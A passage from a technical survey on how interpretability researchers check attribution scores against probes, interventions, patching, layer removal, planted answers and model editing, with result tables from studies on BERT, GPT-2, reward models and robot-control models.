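Unused information affects the two kinds of attribution score differently. A correct output-directed score should be close to zero for a hidden state that the network ignores, even if a probe can read a lot from it. In the final layers of the counting network, where the probe is over 90% accurate, a correct score would be near zero for the object tokens, but it would be substantial in the middle layers, where the probe does poorly. A gradient method whose scores followed the probe's accuracy across this network's layers would be wrong, so a mismatch with probing isn't enough by itself to count against a gradient method.

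Context mixing scores are less affected because they measure what one token contributes to another within a layer, whether or not a later layer uses it. When attention writes the count into CLS in the middle layers, a correct mixing score is high for the tokens that supplied the count, even though swapping CLS at that depth doesn't change the answer. For the same reason, agreement between Value Zeroing and a probe can't show that the transfer identified by Value Zeroing influenced the verb.

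A mismatch between attribution scores and probing results also doesn't show which is at fault. In the experiment with Gemma, the ranking by gradients and the ranking by alignment with the probe hardly agreed, which could have meant that the gradients were unreliable or that the probe was reading something irrelevant. Tiwari and colleagues had to delete features to find out that each ranking was a poor guide by itself and that combining them worked better. Deleting the top features of either ranking changed only 5% to 6% of the answers, and deleting features near the top of both was about twice as effective.

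A mismatch with the probe counts against an attribution method when an intervention also contradicts the attribution score. If replacing a hidden state reliably switches the verb between singular and plural, and the replacement passes the controls for general damage, then an output-directed score near zero for that state is wrong for this replacement, whatever the probe finds. If deleting every known copy of the information changes nothing, a high output-directed score becomes doubtful, though an undetected backup could still explain the result. In BERT, layers 4 to 9 would be the most useful to test, because number is already partly readable at the masked position there, while the verb may still depend on the hidden state of "pictures".

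## Testing attributions against interventions and planted answers

If interventions have to settle disagreements between a probe and an attribution method, researchers can skip the probe and compare the attribution scores with interventions directly. They can also build a network or dataset in which they already know where the information is. Both methods are better suited than a probe to testing output-directed scores, but they also have weaknesses.

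### Leaving out one word

The simplest intervention removes one word and records how much the output changes. For an input *x* and a word *i*, the leave-one-out score is

LOO*ᵢ* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

The blank-out check that Mohebbi and colleagues ran alongside their probing test is a version of this.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses leave-one-out to judge layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP works backwards through the layers, dividing the output score among the inputs while keeping the total constant. Attention multiplies weights by value vectors, so LRP needs a rule for dividing credit between them. The AttnLRP variant gives each factor half the credit and passes the weights' half back through the softmax. The CP-LRP variant treats the attention weights as fixed, as Value Zeroing does, and gives all the credit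 to the value vectors.

You and colleagues show a flaw in the equal split with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6, although both networks compute the same function. Leave-one-out gives every input 24 regardless of the order, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. But these scores add up to 72, so they don't divide the output among the inputs.

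The main experiment used BERT trained to classify sentiment in SST (single sentences from film reviews) and IMDB (complete reviews). Hiding each token in turn gave the leave-one-out scores. The experiment then measured the ordinary correlation between these and each method's scores, averaged over the examples. A second test removed tokens in order of their scores, once from highest to lowest and once from lowest to highest. A larger gap between the two results means that a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones more clearly.

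| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST / IMDB | Gap in the removal test, SST / IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 / 0.00 | 0.12 / −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.35 / 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.83 / 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.78 / 3.14 |

CP-LRP is clearly closer than AttnLRP to leave-one-out on SST, but the two methods hardly differ on IMDB. When You and colleagues applied the CP-LRP rule to one layer at a time, the correlation with leave-one-out improved most in the middle and later layers.

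The last row gives some reason to doubt leave-one-out as a reference. On IMDB, it separates important from unimportant tokens only about half as well as either version of LRP, probably because long reviews repeat themselves. If five words express the same opinion, removing any one of them changes little, so leave-one-out gives all five a low score even though removing them together would change the model's answer. A method that correctly gives these words high scores would then correlate poorly with leave-one-out. You et al. also acknowledge that hiding a token can produce an input unlike those the model was trained on.

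### Swapping components

Leave-one-out tests the whole network, so it can't check a score for a particular layer. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared attribution with patching inside two reward models, which are networks that rate responses. Developers use these ratings to train language models. A reward model computes its rating *r* from the last hidden state *h* as *r* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *w* is a learned vector and *b* is a constant. If we ignore the final normalisation, the residual connections let us split *w* · *h* into one term for the starting vector and one for each attention or feed-forward step. A component's attribution score is the dot product of *w* and its output.

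Both models, Skywork and ArmoRM, have 32 layers and therefore 64 such components. For patching, Nadaf ran each model on the better of two responses, replaced one component's output with its output for the worse response, and recorded the change in the rating. The Spearman correlations between the size of the attribution and the size of the patching effect were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety |
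|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 |

No correlation is above 0.3, and the strongest one is negative. For helpfulness in Skywork, the last three feed-forward networks had the highest attribution scores, with 5.60 for the last one, but the largest patching effect, 30.31, came from the feed-forward network in the first layer.

Much of this difference arises because the attribution score covers only what a component adds directly to the final sum, while patching also covers everything that later layers do with the changed hidden state. A component in the first layer feeds 31 further layers, so it can have a small direct contribution and a large total effect. As with DeepLift and the probe in BERT, a negative correlation can arise because the two measures change with depth in opposite directions. Nadaf reasonably concludes that attribution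 can't replace patching when a researcher needs to make a causal claim.

Nadaf reports patching effects near zero for the late feed-forward networks and suggests that parallel routes compensate for the swap. This is hard to apply to the last feed-forward network, because only the final normalisation comes after it and no other route could compensate. Swapping its output should change the rating by roughly the difference between its contributions to the two responses. The score of 5.60 may not be a difference between the two responses, or the swap may have missed the final position, as could happen if the responses differ in length.

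Each correlation also comes from a single pair of responses, because patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes per pair. The general mismatch appears in both models, but the individual values could be quite different for another pair.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Attribution patching is a cheaper substitute for activation patching. It estimates the effect of replacing a hidden state from a corrupted input with the one from the clean input:

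estimated effect = (*h*_clean − *h*_corrupted) · ∂*M*/∂*h*

Here *M* is the measure of the output, and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The formula resembles gradient times input, with the corrupted hidden state as the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for every layer. The method is meant to predict the result of activation patching, so any difference between the prediction and that result is an error in the estimate.

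Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, measured this error in GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They sampled 10,000 steps from the recorded demonstrations in LIBERO-10, a robotics benchmark, and corrupted the instructions in five ways, from replacing a word with a synonym to deleting the whole instruction. The output measure was the error in the predicted movement. They calculated the gradient estimates for all layers and ran activation patching on some of them.

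The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the actual effects was 0.972 in GR00T and 0.097 in π0.5, where the p-value was 0.45. The p-values imply roughly 100 data points for GR00T and 60 for π0.5, each presumably one layer under one kind of corruption.

Corruptions that reversed a direction, such as "left" for "right", caused the clearest errors. At four layers of π0.5, the estimated effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the actual effects were negative and many times larger in magnitude. Leaving out these corruptions raised the correlation in π0.5 only to 0.251. Wulff and Cangelosi attribute the errors to the linear approximation, which works for small changes but can become inaccurate when many nonlinear steps follow. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the approximation failed in only one.

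A gradient method that has passed a test on one network therefore needs a new test on another. For BERT's agreement sentences, this test would take fairly little compute. A researcher could replace the hidden state of "pictures" with that of "picture" after each of the 12 layers and compare the change in the verb's score with the gradient estimate. With 2,138 sentences, this would take 25,656 short runs.

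### Probes, attributions and interventions on one network

A few studies have applied all three tools to the same network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a predicted result. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that one hidden state stores the sum of the first two. If she is right, running the network on (1, 2, 3) with that hidden state copied from a run on (4, 5, 6) should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Any other answer counts against the hypothesis, even if it differs from the original output of 6.

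Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge the logical relation between sentences such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". It reached 88.5% accuracy on a test set that requires combining the meanings of the parts. One hypothesis was that BERT first computes the relation between the two verbs' objects and stores it in a hidden state. To test this, they took 1,000 sentence pairs and swapped hidden states between every two of them, making a million swaps per location. They looked for the largest group of examples in which all swaps gave the answers the hypothesis predicted. The best location was in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

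Probes trained on 12,800 examples could decode the relation between the objects at nearly every location. Correcting for the probes' own learning ability with a control task made no qualitative difference. But the interventions succeeded at only a few locations. Part of this gap comes from the interventions' stricter criterion, since BERT might make some use of the relation at locations where the swaps did not consistently produce the predicted answer.

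Integrated gradients agreed with the interventions. When two sentences differed at only one position, that position tended to receive a higher score than a position where they matched. But Geiger and colleagues report these scores only for the first layer, because in later layers the scores concentrate on the token from which BERT computes its answer. A correct measure of contribution to the output should concentrate there. The comparison therefore supports using integrated gradients to locate the relevant words, but it can't show whether the method's scores vary correctly across layers.

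Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared rankings of features instead of layers. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the hidden states at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, then trained probes to classify the sentiment of film reviews from those features. One probe was linear, and the other was a small MLP that used 116 features. They applied integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to the probes' outputs. For the MLP, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.04 with a ranking by the size of the probe's weights.

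For the interventions, they strengthened one feature at a time and measured how far GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted. The next table compares the scores with both the size and the direction of this shift. For a linear probe, all three attribution methods give identical scores.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
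| MLP | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| MLP | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| MLP | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| MLP | Size of probe weights | −0.011 | – |
| Linear | All three attribution methods | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The attribution methods agreed much more closely with each other than with the interventions, so their agreement with one another is weak evidence that they are right. The linear probe's weights were the only score that predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards the positive or the negative word.

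However, the attribution methods were used to explain the probe's answer, while the interventions measured GPT-2's answer. Even a perfect explanation of the probe would have a low correlation with the interventions if GPT-2 used different features. The low correlation between the attribution scores and the weights also isn't evidence about probing performance, because the size of a weight doesn't measure how well a probe can read a property.

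### Sentences with several cue words

*How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* makes the most direct comparison of Value Zeroing with patching. BERT and GPT-2 had to predict the last pronoun in biographies where two to six cue words reveal the person's gender. The study used Value Zeroing to measure how much each cue word contributed to the hidden state at the target position. It then replaced the cue's value vector with one from a version of the text about a person of the opposite gender, and recorded the fall in the correct pronoun's probability.

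Both methods pointed mainly to the earlier cues in BERT and to the later ones in GPT-2. This agreement supports Value Zeroing, because only the patching results depend on the final prediction. But the two tests are not entirely independent. Both alter value vectors and keep the attention weights fixed, so neither would detect a cue that works by changing the attention weights.

Value Zeroing and patching disagreed about GPT-2 when the only two cues were a first name and a surname. Patching the first name had the larger effect, contrary to the usual preference for later cues. According to the study, a surname doesn't indicate gender unless the model has memorised the person. Value Zeroing measures anything that enters the hidden state, so its score for the surname can include information that doesn't affect the pronoun.

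Patching had a different problem, because the model could still rely on the other cues when one was replaced. In the fine-tuned BERT, the largest patching effect was above 0.1 with two cues and below 0.01 with six.

### Cosine distance and lost accuracy

Value Zeroing measures change by cosine distance, but a small change in angle can greatly affect later layers. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) examines a related use of this distance. Researchers often score a layer's importance by the cosine distance between the hidden states that enter and leave it, then remove the lowest-scoring layers to shrink the model.

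Hinostroza and colleagues removed 28 middle layers one at a time from each of three language models and measured the change in accuracy on ten tasks. The correlation between this change and the cosine score was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. A negative correlation is expected, because removing a more important layer should lower accuracy more. The cosine score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. An exact match among 28 ranks is a strict requirement, but random ranking would be wrong only slightly more often, in 96.4% of cases. They classed 53.6% of the ranks as substantially wrong.

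Layer 16 of OLMo had a low cosine score, yet removing it cut accuracy by an average of 66%. Hinostroza and colleagues also prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any small positive number, there is a transformer with perfect accuracy in which the least important layer by cosine distance has that number as its score, yet removing the layer lowers accuracy to zero. In the proof, this layer makes a tiny change that later layers amplify, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

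The same thing could happen within a layer. Suppose the hidden state at the masked position is (10, 3, 0.1), and later layers predict "do" if the third number is positive and "does" if it is negative. Zeroing the value vector of "pictures" gives (10, 3, −0.1), which changes the verb to "does" but is only about 0.0002 from the original state in cosine distance. Zeroing the separator's value vector gives (10, 0, 0.1), which doesn't change the verb but is about 0.042 from the original. If no other token matters, Value Zeroing gives "pictures" 0.4% of the total.

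The scores would still correctly measure context mixing, but not influence on the verb. The experiments removed whole layers, so they don't show how often Value Zeroing would miss a decisive word in practice. Value Zeroing's high cue alignment in BERT suggests that the extreme case is uncommon for agreement. Labiosa and colleagues found a stronger mismatch across layers, with a negative correlation between cosine distance and patching recovery in two models.

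### Planted answers

The measurements in all the references so far come from networks whose workings are unknown. With a planted answer, the researcher decides in advance where the information is, then checks whether a method finds it.

Geiger and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The network receives three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and has three hidden units that compute *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can read *i* + *j* perfectly from the first unit, although that unit has no effect on the output. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the units scores of 0, 6 and 0, which is correct.

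In a second example, one unit adds 3 and 4, another adds 5 and 2, and the output is the sum of the two units. Integrated gradients gives each unit a score of 7. These scores are correct too, but they don't show that the units combine different inputs.

Larger tests plant the answer in one of three places:

- **The training data.** *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022) describes a test in which researchers insert artificial words that give away the label, train a text classifier, and confirm that it relies on them. A good attribution method should then rank these words highest.
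- **The weights.** Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step of the computation has a known location.
- **The training objective.** InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers, uses interchange interventions during training to make each network follow a specified algorithm. Its weights look more like those of an ordinary network than compiled weights do.

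The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, includes both a network of the third kind and ordinary language models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that carry out a task. The benchmark can check the selected connections directly in the network with a known answer, but in ordinary models it has to measure how well the selected parts reproduce the full model's behaviour. Attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to switch off did best in this part.

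Xie and Al-Moubayed planted an answer in the input of an ordinary model. Their protocol, with 100 pairs of sentences, was:

1. Delete the only sentiment word from a sentence, or add a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence.
2. Run GPT-2 on both versions and check whether its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moves in the expected direction. It did in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.
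3. Record which sparse-autoencoder features changed. These are the features that an attribution method should find.
4. Mix them with randomly chosen features and calculate the AUROC, which is the probability that the method ranks a changed feature above one of the others. Chance is 0.5.
5. Switch off individual features in the edited sentence and correlate the effects with the attribution scores.

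| Edit | Score | AUROC | Correlation with effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.536 |
| Insertion | Attribution averaged over sentences | 0.792 | 0.458 |
| Insertion | Probe weights | 0.610 | 0.167 |
| Deletion | SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.520 | 0.254 |
| Deletion | Attribution averaged over sentences | 0.509 | 0.163 |
| Deletion | Probe weights | 0.503 | −0.099 |

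The attribution methods found the features of an added clause fairly well but did no better than chance when a word was deleted. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly. A simpler explanation may be that the deletion switches off the relevant features, and attribution methods tend to give low scores to features that are inactive in the edited sentence.

The answer is also only partly planted, because the researchers know which words they changed but infer the relevant features from changes in activation. GPT-2 may not use every feature that changed. A compiled network avoids this uncertainty because its builder decides how each part affects the output.

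A method that recovers planted answers may still fail on ordinary models. Every step in the hand-built examples is linear, so integrated gradients has no approximation error there. Compiled networks tend to keep each piece of information in its own place and have few backup routes, while BERT spreads information over many dimensions and carries grammatical number through several tokens. Inserted shortcuts are usually much simpler than grammar. A method's accuracy doesn't always carry over even between two ordinary models built for the same kind of task, as the contrast between GR00T and π0.5 shows.

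A failure is therefore more informative than a success. If a method can't find a known answer in a simple network, there is little reason to trust it in BERT. A useful test for layer profiles would be to train a real version of the invented four-layer network, in which one chosen layer copies the subject's number to the masked position, so that the correct scores are known. Training several such networks, each with a different copying layer, would show whether a method's scores follow the copying or merely rise with depth.

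### Finding a fact and editing it

Attributions could also be tested by how well they guide edits to a model. If a method correctly locates a piece of knowledge, one might expect that location to be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using causal tracing to locate facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the vectors of a fact's subject until the model no longer produces the answer. It then restores one clean hidden state, or a few neighbouring ones, and measures how much of the answer's probability returns.

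In one study, researchers edited the feed-forward weights at different layers to replace one fact with another, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit, and the layer number alone was a far better predictor. The researchers also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing a fact. Only one of these showed a relation with the tracing results, and even there the layer number predicted success better.

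Causal tracing may still give the right locations. Tracing identifies which hidden states carry the fact when the model recalls it, while editing tests where a weight change can override the answer. An edit in a later layer can replace an answer that earlier layers have already retrieved. The adapter experiments of Labiosa and colleagues showed a similar gap between patching and repair.

Later work has made successful editing look even less reliable as a reference. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the full model. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) is more favourable to localisation. It found that when researchers changed only the components that look up a fact, the fact's removal held up better against questions in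 another form and attempts to reteach it. Location may therefore affect how well an edit lasts, even if many locations allow the edit to succeed at first.

### The references compared

| Reference used | Question answered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Can a classifier read the property from this hidden state? | The network may not use what the probe reads |
| Another attribution method | Do the two methods give similar scores? | They can share the same errors or explain different things |
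| Leave-one-out | How much does the output change without this word? | It undervalues words that repeat the same information, and it doesn't separate layers |
| Activation patching | How much does the output change if this hidden state or component is replaced? | Backup routes can hide an effect, and a swap can create an unnatural combination |
| Interchange intervention | Does a swap change the output as a proposed algorithm predicts? | It needs a specific hypothesis and a very large number of runs |
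| Removing a layer | How much accuracy does the model lose without this layer? | It measures everything the layer does, including work unrelated to the property |
| Planted answer | Does the method find a location known in advance? | Success may not carry over to ordinary networks |
| Success of an edit | Can a change at this location alter the answer? | Edits can succeed where the network did not store the information |
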